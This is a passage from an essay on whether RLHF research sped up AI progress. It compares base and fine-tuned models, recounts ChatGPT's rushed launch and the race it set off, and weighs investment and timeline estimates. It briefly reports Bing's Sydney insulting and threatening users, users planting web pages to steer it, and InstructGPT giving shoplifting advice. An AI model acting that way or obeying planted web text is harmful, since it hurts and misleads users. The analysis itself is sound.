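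OpenAI ran a similar check on GPT-4, a much stronger model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7 percent on the multiple-choice sections of a set of exams, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0. Some individual scores changed much more. The RLHF model gained ten points on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination and nearly twelve on a chemistry olympiad paper, but lost about five on SAT math and seven on SAT writing. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed what the base model could do.

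A multiple-choice exam is relatively easy for a base model because it only has to pick a letter. OpenAI did not compare the base and RLHF models on questions that needed a written answer, because its method of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. Those questions are also much closer to what people use a chatbot for. The exam results are good evidence that RLHF gave GPT-4 little new knowledge, but they don't show how much more useful it made the model.

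### The gain measured in computing power

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure improvements of this kind on a common scale. For each one, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed to get the same result by training a bigger base model, and called this the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a technique improves a model as much as training it with five times the computing power would, the gain is 5.

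They worked from published results and ran no new experiments. In the InstructGPT contractors' ratings, supervised fine-tuning improved on well-prompted GPT-3 by more than making the model 30 times larger would have. RLHF then improved on the supervised model by more than making it 130 times larger would have. Multiplied together, the two gains equal more than a 3,900-fold increase in size, and the training cost a tiny fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

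This number measures people's preferences, which are exactly what RLHF trains a model to satisfy, so it doesn't settle the argument in Habryka's favour. Davidson and colleagues point out that InstructGPT improved little or not at all on most standard tests. They found a large gain, of more than 130, on only three tests, one of truthfulness and two of summarizing.

Even those three are weaker evidence than they look. Davidson and colleagues warn that a huge gain can mean only that extra computing power does little to improve scores on a particular test, and that seems to have happened here. In Ouyang and colleagues' results, GPT-3's summarizing score rose from 0.182 to 0.197 between the smallest model and the middle one, then stopped rising. On truthfulness, with a standard question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 did worse than the smallest. The published table also gives every model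 identical scores on the two summarizing tests, which looks like a copying mistake, so they may really be one test.

Estimates of the gain from the same RLHF training range from nothing to nearly 4,000-fold, depending on whether one measures what the model knows or how much people like its answers. Most disagreements about whether RLHF "improved capabilities" come from that choice of measure.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

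Two models that OpenAI sold to software developers in 2022 provide another comparison. Commenters on Christiano's post, citing OpenAI's documentation, explained how their training differed. For text-davinci-002, OpenAI had people rate a model's outputs, then used supervised fine-tuning to imitate the highest-rated ones. For text-davinci-003, it trained a reward model and used PPO, which is RLHF in the narrow sense. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only a few days before ChatGPT.

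Christiano supported his claim about imitation with side-by-side comparisons he had seen, which suggested a real but modest difference between the two. Users disagreed about how large the difference felt. One had found text-davinci-002's dialogue unimpressive in small Turing tests, and noticed that ChatGPT was much better the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and "much more annoying".

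The comparison is a poor test of what would have happened without RLHF, because text-davinci-002 already learned from people's ratings of a model's own outputs. One commenter argued that repeatedly training a model to imitate the best of its own answers is a form of reinforcement learning. Another objected that reinforcement learning normally works out which earlier steps led to a good result, and this kind of training does not. If the first commenter is right, OpenAI used RLHF in the broad sense on both models, and the gap between them shows only what a reward model and PPO add to a simpler use of the same feedback. It was also unclear whether the highly rated outputs came from a model already trained with RLHF. If they did, text-davinci-002 partly imitated the results of RLHF.

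The gap could instead overstate RLHF's effect, because OpenAI may have trained text-davinci-003 on different text to begin with, or improved it by some other method at the same time. The comparison shows that by 2022 OpenAI had a cheaper technique that got fairly close to RLHF's results, but not that people who knew nothing about learning from human ratings would have got as close.

### A thousand examples, or three

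After ChatGPT's release, researchers outside OpenAI began to test how much of this training a good assistant needed. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, where most of them worked, on only 1,000 examples. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote most of the others themselves, in the even tone of a helpful assistant.

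They then had people compare LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. The judges rated LIMA's answer as good or better 65 percent of the time against text-davinci-003, 58 percent against Google's Bard and 43 percent against GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities from its original training on text, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to answer in.

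These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, but it still did remarkably well against a model trained with RLHF, given how little fine-tuning it had. The two were built on different base models, however, so some of LIMA's success may be due to Meta's base model. LIMA's training data also reflected human preferences, because the researchers had picked high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and taken the top answer to each. And by the spring of 2023 anyone could see what a popular assistant's answers looked like, which made it easier to put together a thousand good ones.

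Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and did no fine-tuning. They first measured how much fine-tuning changes what a model writes. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Lin and colleagues had a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests, and at each token checked what the base model would have written next, given the same answer up to that point. The base model's first choice matched the fine-tuned model's token 78 percent of the time, and its top three choices included that token 92 percent of the time. Most of the remaining tokens expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and the models differed more near the beginning of an answer.

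The researchers then gave base models a general instruction and the same three examples of well-presented answers, whatever the user asked. Some strong base models prompted this way matched or beat their fine-tuned versions, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

The percentages make the effect of fine-tuning look smaller than it is. A substantial difference in six percent of the tokens in a 200-token answer affects twelve tokens, and one of them may be the "cannot" that turns a set of instructions into a refusal. The method also helps the base model, which only has to continue an answer that the fine-tuned model has begun. Lin and colleagues modelled the style of their three examples on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They therefore showed that a short prompt can reproduce much of what RLHF does once somebody has seen the result,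 which is easier than producing that result for the first time.

These results support Christiano on the narrow point that RLHF was not the only way to get good typical answers from a strong base model. Companies still kept using RLHF, perhaps partly because the tests mostly measured the quality of ordinary answers, while a company with millions of users also has to worry about the worst ones.

### Sydney and the worst answers

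In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users discovered that its internal name was Sydney, and some got it to insult and threaten them. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney by fine-tuning it on examples of conversation, without OpenAI's RLHF process. Habryka saw this as a natural experiment. If Branwen was right, he argued, Sydney showed what the next-best method could achieve after a few months' work, and the result was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

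Another commenter instead concluded from Gwern's account that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. The commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though both were made without RLHF. The commenter thought good supervised fine-tuning on highly rated data would have produced a much better model. Habryka agreed that data quality might explain the failure, but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would remain substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's.

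Both sides based their arguments on a guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in being able to search the web, and some users put up pages for it to find in order to steer what it said. The episode is therefore weak evidence about RLHF.

One commenter guessed that RLHF was only modestly better than supervised fine-tuning at producing good answers but considerably better at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. Another replied that how much bad answers matter depends on the use, since someone who asks for five answers and keeps the best has no reason to care how bad the worst one is.

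Suppose two chatbots give equally good answers almost all the time, but one says something disgraceful once in a thousand conversations and the other once in a hundred thousand (the figures are invented). A test with 300 prompts would probably find no difference between them. Over a million conversations a day, the first would say something disgraceful about a thousand times and the second about ten. The text-davinci comparison and the LIMA ratings both resemble the 300-prompt test. They can support the claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF for typical answers, but they give a company little evidence about whether it can risk releasing the product.

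RLHF plausibly helps with the worst answers because the model produces its own answers, including bad ones, and people's judgements count against those. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only what to do. Habryka made the related argument that with supervised data it would have been much harder to control a chatbot in detail and keep it from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

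But RLHF prevents only what the raters mark down. The researchers had told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and the model helped even with harmful requests. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT offered advice on shoplifting, while GPT-3 produced other questions, such as how to get away with murder. When the researchers told the models to be as biased and offensive as possible, the full-size InstructGPT scored 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

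Anthropic, by contrast, had paid people to provoke its models into harmful answers and used about 42,000 comparisons from these conversations in training. Bai and colleagues found that models trained to be both helpful and harmless were much less harmful, and much harder to provoke, than models trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone.

LIMA did poorly on this kind of prompt. It responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten in which the user meant harm, and it was especially likely to fail when the harmful purpose was implicit. This result gives Habryka only limited support, because LIMA was trained on just 13 examples of how to handle such requests. No supervised model in these experiments received nearly as much safety training as Anthropic gave its RLHF models. ChatGPT's training therefore probably made disasters rarer, but it is uncertain how much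 of that was due to reinforcement learning and how much to the effort that went into the data.

### New abilities or old ones

The exam results and the work on cheap substitutes for RLHF suggest that it mostly draws out what a base model has already learned, which fits Christiano's distinction between making AI more useful and making it more dangerous. Whether reinforcement learning can do more than that matters more now, because developers also use a kind called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. They train models on mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a computer can check, so the reward does not have to come from a prediction of what people like.

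*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether such training lets a model solve problems that were beyond its base model. The researchers used a measure called pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model gets right at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a certain problem on any one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

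$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A 2 percent of the time and problem B 1 percent of the time. On a single attempt, it will nearly always fail. With 256 attempts, it has a 99 percent chance of solving A and a 92 percent chance of solving B. Suppose reinforcement learning then raises the success rate on A to 60 percent but lowers it on B to zero. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 30 percent across the two problems, twenty times the base model's 1.5 percent. But with 256 attempts, the trained model solves only A, while the base model will probably solve both.

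The researchers found much the same pattern in several families of models. They concluded that the base models already had all the lines of reasoning the trained models used, and that training had made the successful ones more common while losing some others. One would expect this from the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, which raises or lowers the probability of answers the model could already give.

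The finding applied to the training methods then in common use, and another method has since produced a different result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. It then gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems and uses reinforcement learning to consolidate the new ways of reasoning. The method improved the success rate both on a single attempt and over 256 attempts, for base models from three families. However, the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have discovered it unaided.

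Neither experiment used RLHF, so they are evidence about it only by analogy. The nearest direct evidence is from Anthropic's programming tests in 2022, in which Bai and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts at each problem. The RLHF model beat the base model at every number of attempts, so in that case training had not narrowed what the model could do. But the base model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a few examples, so RLHF had probably not taught the model anything new about programming.

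Drawing out an ability can matter as much in practice as adding one. A customer who doesn't know the right answer can't pick it out from 256 attempts, and a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries is useless for most purposes, including most dangerous ones. Christiano's distinction is therefore less sharp than it sounds. If a base model has a harmful skill that it rarely shows, training it to reliably do what people ask will make that skill available, unless the raters also teach it to refuse.

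Base models still do much worse than finished ones when people simply ask them for something. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tested models on literary and linguistic analysis. On the 222 questions that all the models answered, human graders gave 2.7 percent of the available marks to the base version of DeepSeek V3 and 2.5 percent to the base version of Ministral 3, a smaller model. The finished versions scored far higher with the same number of parameters, so size could not explain the difference. The base models had answered every question, but their answers rarely contained the analysis the questions called for. The finished versions had different prompts and length limits, and had been through everything their developers did after the original training, so RLHF can account for only part of the improvement.

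## How ChatGPT's release set off a race, and estimates of the time lost

However much RLHF had improved OpenAI's models, the company still had to decide to release one to the public. It started building a chatbot early in 2022 and nearly dropped it. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reported that a team at OpenAI wanted to use reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 more obedient, and chose a chatbot because conversation would supply constant feedback. The first testers were lukewarm because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described releasing the general chatbot as something close to a final gamble.

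Christiano distinguishes RLHF from the easy chat format, which he credits with most of ChatGPT's impact, but this history makes the two harder to separate. If Kahn's account is right, OpenAI adopted the chat format partly because it suited training on feedback. Chatbots didn't require RLHF, since other companies had built them without it, but OpenAI adopted the two together.

### Two weeks in November

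In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. The order confused some of them. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) reports that they had spent the year working toward GPT-4, which the company planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. Some executives now feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. They also thought that feedback from users of an older model would help them improve the new one. Staff updated a chatbot they had set aside, and ChatGPT went online thirteen days after the order.

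Roose did not say which rival the executives had in mind. Reuters named Anthropic in a June 2026 report, which Daily Sabah carried as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter said that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, then told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could. OpenAI officials had earlier considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Both reports rely on anonymous insiders, some of whom may be the same people, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

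OpenAI gave a more modest reason in its launch announcement, writing that ChatGPT would be free during a "research preview" so that the company could learn about its strengths and weaknesses from users. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, but told Kahn this was a coincidence. It may have had all of these motives, but the rumour best explains the two-week deadline.

Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a hit. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that executives had spent a whole meeting on whether to release it. He recalled that people "were not 100% sure" it was right or worth their time, as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*. Liam Fedus, the company's head of post-training, said in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that it "couldn't even do arithmetic." Fedus also told Heaven,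 in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the team had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. Meta's recent attempts were also discouraging, since its chatbot BlenderBot had flopped and it had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days.

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2023). Brockman announced a million users within five days. According to the same passage, many employees who had not worked on the launch, including some in safety roles, did not notice it.

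### Blaming the release instead of the research

Christiano thinks that people who regret the race should criticise ChatGPT's release. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he allowed that one could reasonably call it "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". In another online exchange after the launch, he argued that ChatGPT had generated so much hype because OpenAI let anybody use it at the company's expense. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research with almost no publicity, although it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. Christiano considered this a reasonable model of good behaviour. He thought people who want to slow AI down should object to laboratories seeking an advantage by generating hype, but not to safety research that makes products more viable, because avoiding such research would mean giving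 up a lot and would slow progress very little.

The assistant was the first version of Claude, which Anthropic trained in early 2022. The company later said it had held Claude back to do safety research. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper on how AI companies can show that they take safety seriously. She and her co-authors wrote that by delaying Claude until another company had released a comparable product, Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. Orland (2023) reported that the paper had allegedly displeased Altman.

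If the Reuters report is accurate, though, rumours about Anthropic's withheld assistant helped start the race by prompting OpenAI to rush out its own chatbot. Anthropic launched Claude a few months later. A laboratory that withholds a working assistant can't easily stop competitors from hearing about it and wondering when it will be released. Safety researchers would also have contributed to the race in a second way, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI promising to put safety first.

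Critics of RLHF can reply that companies are more likely to release a product once it is usable. Altman could demand a chatbot in two weeks only because his staff already had a presentable one. The big technology companies also had systems that could chat, but had held back. *Big Tech Muscles In* (Weise, Metz and colleagues, 2023), which drew on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers, reports that the companies feared rogue chatbots, economic disruption and legal trouble. If fear of misbehaviour kept them from releasing chatbots, RLHF removed a reason for caution by making chatbots behave better.

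But Weise and colleagues also found that such fears mattered much less once ChatGPT was out. A competitor had gone first, so waiting now looked more dangerous than releasing something flawed, even though the other companies' models were no safer than before. This supports Christiano's view that the release did damage of its own. RLHF made a release possible, but the decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022 changed which risks other companies thought they could take.

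Christiano's criticism of OpenAI may be too harsh in one respect. He said it wasn't obvious that the company had generated hype deliberately, but that hype was likely enough that nobody there could have been very worried about it. The staff who placed bets did not think hype was likely. Altman later said he would have expected about a tenth of the attention. When Brockman tweeted in December that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth. OpenAI seems to have badly misjudged what it was releasing. Still, it was hurrying to get ahead of a rival, so it presumably wanted some attention.

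### Users, rivals and money

Two months after the launch, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to two people who gave Roose the figures. A better-known estimate of 100 million users came from Similarweb, a company that infers web traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison considered the insiders' number much more reliable. Even that lower number meant ChatGPT had grown far faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach ten million users. ChatGPT was free to use, but Altman said each conversation cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing. Roose estimated that this added up to millions of dollars a week. OpenAI soon introduced a subscription at $20 a month.

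Within weeks, Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency. *Neuron Makers*, an account of the period, dates the New York Times report about Google's alarm to 21 December 2022. Google earned most of its money from search, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could take users away from pages of links and advertisements. By early February it was speeding up work on more than a dozen AI products. It launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The Chinese company Baidu was also preparing a chatbot for that month. Sarah Myers West, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, described the competition as "a race to the bottom" in the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*.

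Microsoft announced in late January 2023 that it would invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI, bringing its total to $13 billion. Under the terms Kahn described, Microsoft would receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back the $13 billion, and 49 percent after that until it had made a profit of $92 billion. OpenAI had no profits yet. It had projected revenue of just under $30 million and a loss of $544.5 million for 2022, and it now forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024.

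OpenAI's 2022 revenue suggests that RLHF by itself was not worth a fortune. Customers could use models trained on human feedback for most of that year, but they paid the company very little. Demand rose after OpenAI combined a stronger model with a conversational format and opened a free page that required no programming. RLHF may still have been necessary, since the same page with a worse-behaved model might have been withdrawn, as Galactica was.

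The sums have grown much larger since then. According to Wisconsin School of Business' *The AI Arms Race When Every Chatbot Looks the Same*, two years after the launch ChatGPT had 400 million active users, and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $315 billion or more on buildings and equipment in a single year. Investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $29 billion in January 2023, and by June 2026 it was seeking a valuation of around $1 trillion. Anthropic was reportedly trying to raise $300 million when Roose wrote in early 2023. In November 2026 it raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, which the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever.

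### Growth that had already begun

None of these figures measures how much of the growth ChatGPT caused. Microsoft had been working with OpenAI since 2016 and had invested $3 billion. OpenAI was raising money before anyone knew that ChatGPT would succeed. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was popular in the summer of 2022, and Christiano pointed out that new companies built on language models were already raising money at valuations of a billion dollars. GPT-4 was nearly finished. If OpenAI had cancelled ChatGPT, a lot of money would still have gone into AI in 2023.

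The longer trend supports the same conclusion. *CAIAC Papers Week 3* (2025), a set of reading notes on AI trends, puts growth in the computing power used to train the leading models at four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024, which covers twelve years before ChatGPT and two years after it. It might not be possible to tell from the growth rate alone when ChatGPT came out.

But a steady growth rate does not prove that ChatGPT made no difference. The same notes estimate that chips improve by a factor of only 1.35 a year. To get four to five times as much computing power each year, developers must make up the remaining factor of three or more, mainly by using more chips. That was cheap when the largest training runs cost thousands of dollars. Once they cost hundreds of millions, the trend could continue only with much more funding, which ChatGPT may have persuaded investors to provide. On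 this view, growth would have slowed without ChatGPT, so its effect would not appear as a change in the trend.

Nobody can observe how much people would have invested without ChatGPT, so everything depends on estimates.

### Ten billion dollars

In the first estimate, Habryka suggested treating ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities research, because it had set Google and Microsoft racing and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano found this "totally unreasonable" and doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added even $10 billion to OpenAI's own valuation, because investors were also paying for GPT-4, DALL-E and the programming model Codex. Habryka answered that he had meant investment in the whole industry, much of it inside Google.

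Christiano then asked how much was invested in AI in total and how much that varied. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside large ones. He thought the total might vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded.

| | Total of $200 billion | Total of $500 billion |
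|---|---|---|
| Variation from year to year (half the total) | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| Part that depends on products (half of that) | $50 billion | $125 billion |
| $10 billion as a share of that part | 20% | 8% |
| $10 billion as a share of all investment | 5% | 2% |

Habryka thought that ChatGPT, as the most successful AI product in years, plausibly accounted for 8 to 20 percent of the product-related variation. Much of his disagreement with Christiano about dollars came from how they defined investment. Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was defining it, he said he was probably happy to accept a rise of 2 to 5 percent.

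Another commenter thought the totals were inflated. If each of four big companies invested $50 billion, and every new employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would have to hire about 55,000 people. Their entire workforces were only about two to four times that size. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. With Habryka's $100 billion for new companies, the total is $150 billion, and ChatGPT's share rises to nearly 7 percent. The commenter admitted that the equipment figure might be far too low, in which case the companies could spend vast sums on computing without hiring so many people. The later spending plans of the big four suggest that it was too low.

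Christiano and Habryka also both assumed that the credit given to different causes had to add up to a fixed total, a mathematical mistake that made Habryka's figure look less plausible than it was. Christiano objected that if ChatGPT deserved credit for $10 billion, so many other things would deserve similar credit that their effects would add up to far more than the variation in investment. His examples included OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest and Google's early decision not to build much larger language models, and he argued that all of them together had to add up to 100 percent of the variance. Habryka's sums likewise divided a fixed $50–125 billion among products.

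A later comment pointed out that variances add up in this way and effects do not. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is a measure of how large a typical swing is. When $n$ causes are independent of one another,

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total and $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_n$ are those of the separate causes. Suppose a hundred independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion. In billions of dollars, the variance is 100 × 10², or 10,000, and its square root is 100. The total typically swings by only $100 billion, although the hundred effects would come to $1,000 billion if they all pointed the same way. Usually many of them cancel out.

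If the $50–125 billion in Habryka's calculation is a standard deviation, then a $10 billion effect accounts for (10/50)², or 4 percent, of the product-related variance at the low end of that range and (10/125)², or 0.6 percent, at the high end. Habryka had thought he needed to justify 20 percent and 8 percent, and he agreed that he had been "thinking of the math a bit wrong". The corrected figures are easily compatible with a $10 billion effect, but they don't show that there was one. The correction also assumes independent causes, and ChatGPT depended on OpenAI's existence.

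In hindsight, $10 billion looks small, since Anthropic raised about eight times as much in one sale of shares. But later totals are weak evidence of how much investment ChatGPT caused, because the other causes of investment were growing too.

### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5 percent increase in total investment would bring *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, one or two weeks sooner. If the increase lasted only a year, he expected a gain of less than a week. He thought ChatGPT had also sped things up in other ways. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

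A simple calculation helps to show where such numbers come from. If investment grows by a proportion $g$ each year, then a lasting increase of a proportion $b$ brings any given level of spending forward by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1+b)}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years}$$

If investment would otherwise have grown by 50 percent a year, an extra 2 percent brings spending forward by about two and a half weeks, and an extra 5 percent by about six. If investment would have doubled every year, the same increases bring it forward by only about one and a half to three and a half weeks. The shift is smaller when growth is faster because the industry would have reached the higher level of spending sooner anyway. AGI would be brought forward by less than spending, since research also needs skilled people, new ideas and time for experiments. Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks is therefore reasonable for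 a 2 to 5 percent increase.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He started from the same amount of money as Christiano but thought each dollar would shorten timelines three to five times as much as a dollar of other AI investment, because he expected more of it to go directly into attempts to build AGI. Much AI investment pays for applications such as better advertising or self-driving cars. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, though he said he was hugely uncertain about this. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which closes much of the gap between their estimates.

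The rest came from two further assumptions. Habryka thought the extra investment would attract more investment, and he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race between companies. A small chance of a very large effect can account for most of an average. If there were a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by two years, that chance alone would add about five weeks to the estimate, even if the most likely effect was a week or two. Two people could therefore agree about what probably happened and still give estimates many weeks apart.

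Rare large effects might also go in the other direction. One commenter suggested that Google and Microsoft might welcome regulation, since large companies can bear costs that would badly hurt smaller competitors, and that public alarm over ChatGPT could make it easier to pass. Habryka expected the opposite. If both outcomes are possible, the average effect depends on which is more likely, and in early 2023 there was little evidence about that.

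Christiano regarded *replaceability* as another huge correction. If something else would soon have attracted the same money, then ChatGPT only made the money arrive sooner, and he thought it more sensible to ask how much money was involved and how much sooner it came. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI had considered releasing a chat assistant in March 2023, so the November release may have brought forward the arrival of a popular chatbot by about three and a half months. If the March version would have attracted the same $10 billion, the earlier release changed only when the money arrived, not the total. Christiano doesn't think this makes such effects trivial. He remarked elsewhere in the discussion that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anything has is to make things happen sooner.

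The March assistant would also have used RLHF. Both men's estimates in weeks are of ChatGPT's effect, not of RLHF's. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so on his figures RLHF accounts for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought imitation would have done nearly as well as RLHF, so he would attribute only a small part of his one to four weeks to it.

### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

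Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote with what he called a wild guess about his own effect on AI progress. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had made him one of the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, but not one of the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. He called this "a big acceleration" in some sense, and thought it would be wrong to dismiss it.

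Christiano has also estimated the effect of alignment research in general. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without giving any thought to spillover, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He reasoned that even having a tenth more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3 percent, because researchers get in one another's way and much depends on computing power, and that people who aren't trying to speed up progress should have a smaller effect.

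Over ten years, one percent comes to about five weeks, which is more than Christiano's highest estimate for ChatGPT. His argument also concerns the average alignment project, so it doesn't settle an accusation about an exceptional one. If most projects do nothing for capabilities and one in a hundred helps enormously, the average may be low and the critics may still be right about that one. Another participant in the discussion cited RLHF as a safety researcher's idea that had mattered a great deal for capabilities. Christiano agreed that details could overturn a rough argument like his, but he thought that safety researchers usually overestimated their own importance.

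He more readily accepted a different version of the charge. In his view, the field of AI had consistently put too much effort into clever ideas and too little into building larger models. Safety-minded people at OpenAI helped correct this by training GPT-3, and he thought work of that kind accounted for almost all of the acceleration safety researchers might have caused. They built GPT-3 deliberately, expecting a big advance in capabilities, so it was not a side effect of alignment research. If he was right, RLHF deserves little of the blame, but the people who developed it are not cleared, since many of them also worked on language models.

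### How much time a delay buys

In another online discussion, after GPT-4's release, one participant guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months, mainly by causing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. The Reuters report has since made the claim about ChatGPT more credible. Another participant objected that releasing a product some months early did not necessarily mean transformative AI would be built that many months early. The first replied that the effect should be larger than the head start, because an early product brings in investment and talent early, and these compound.

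Recent modeling suggests that delaying one company's next model delays dangerous capabilities by much less. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that in late 2026 Anthropic put off *pretraining* its next model, the stage that produces a base model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect would be small because research and development would continue during the pause.

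A delay that recurs with every new model has a much larger effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland reported that applying this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126.

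In these models, postponing one training run delays AGI by about 5 to 7 percent of the length of the postponement, while a repeated wait can delay it by more than twice the length of the wait. If ChatGPT's head start of three and a half months had as small an effect for its length as Anthropic's pause, it would have brought AGI forward by between five days and about a week, near the bottom of Christiano's range. If the head start changed how much companies spent on every model they built afterwards, the effect could be far larger, as Habryka thought. The modelling is also about 2026, when AI systems already do much of the research, and a pause at one company is very different from a rush of money into many. It gives good reason to doubt that releasing a chatbot months early brings AGI forward by months, but it can't show whether the effect was four weeks or sixteen.

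## Whether similar techniques would have arrived anyway

All these estimates in weeks depend on what would have happened otherwise, and people who argue about RLHF have three alternatives in mind. In one, nobody ever uses RLHF, and companies make their assistants some other way. In another, safety researchers don't work on the method, and somebody else develops it later. In the most drastic, the AI safety community never exists, and perhaps OpenAI doesn't either.

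Evidence that matters a great deal for one of these questions can hardly matter for another. Habryka's argument about Sydney, Microsoft's misbehaving chatbot, is about a world without RLHF. His observation that no independent laboratory had the method is relevant only to how much later it would have arrived. Someone could reasonably think that RLHF had good substitutes and still think that the safety community as a whole brought powerful AI years closer.

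### Assistants built without RLHF

Several groups outside OpenAI were trying to make language models easier to talk to or instruct before ChatGPT came out. These were the best known:

| System | Announced | Training | Open to the public before ChatGPT? | Ties to safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | Learned from social-media conversations | No | None known |
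| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | Supervised fine-tuning, plus learned ratings used to choose among answers | Small trials from August 2022 | None known |
| FLAN (Google) | September 2021 | Supervised fine-tuning on written instructions | No | None known |
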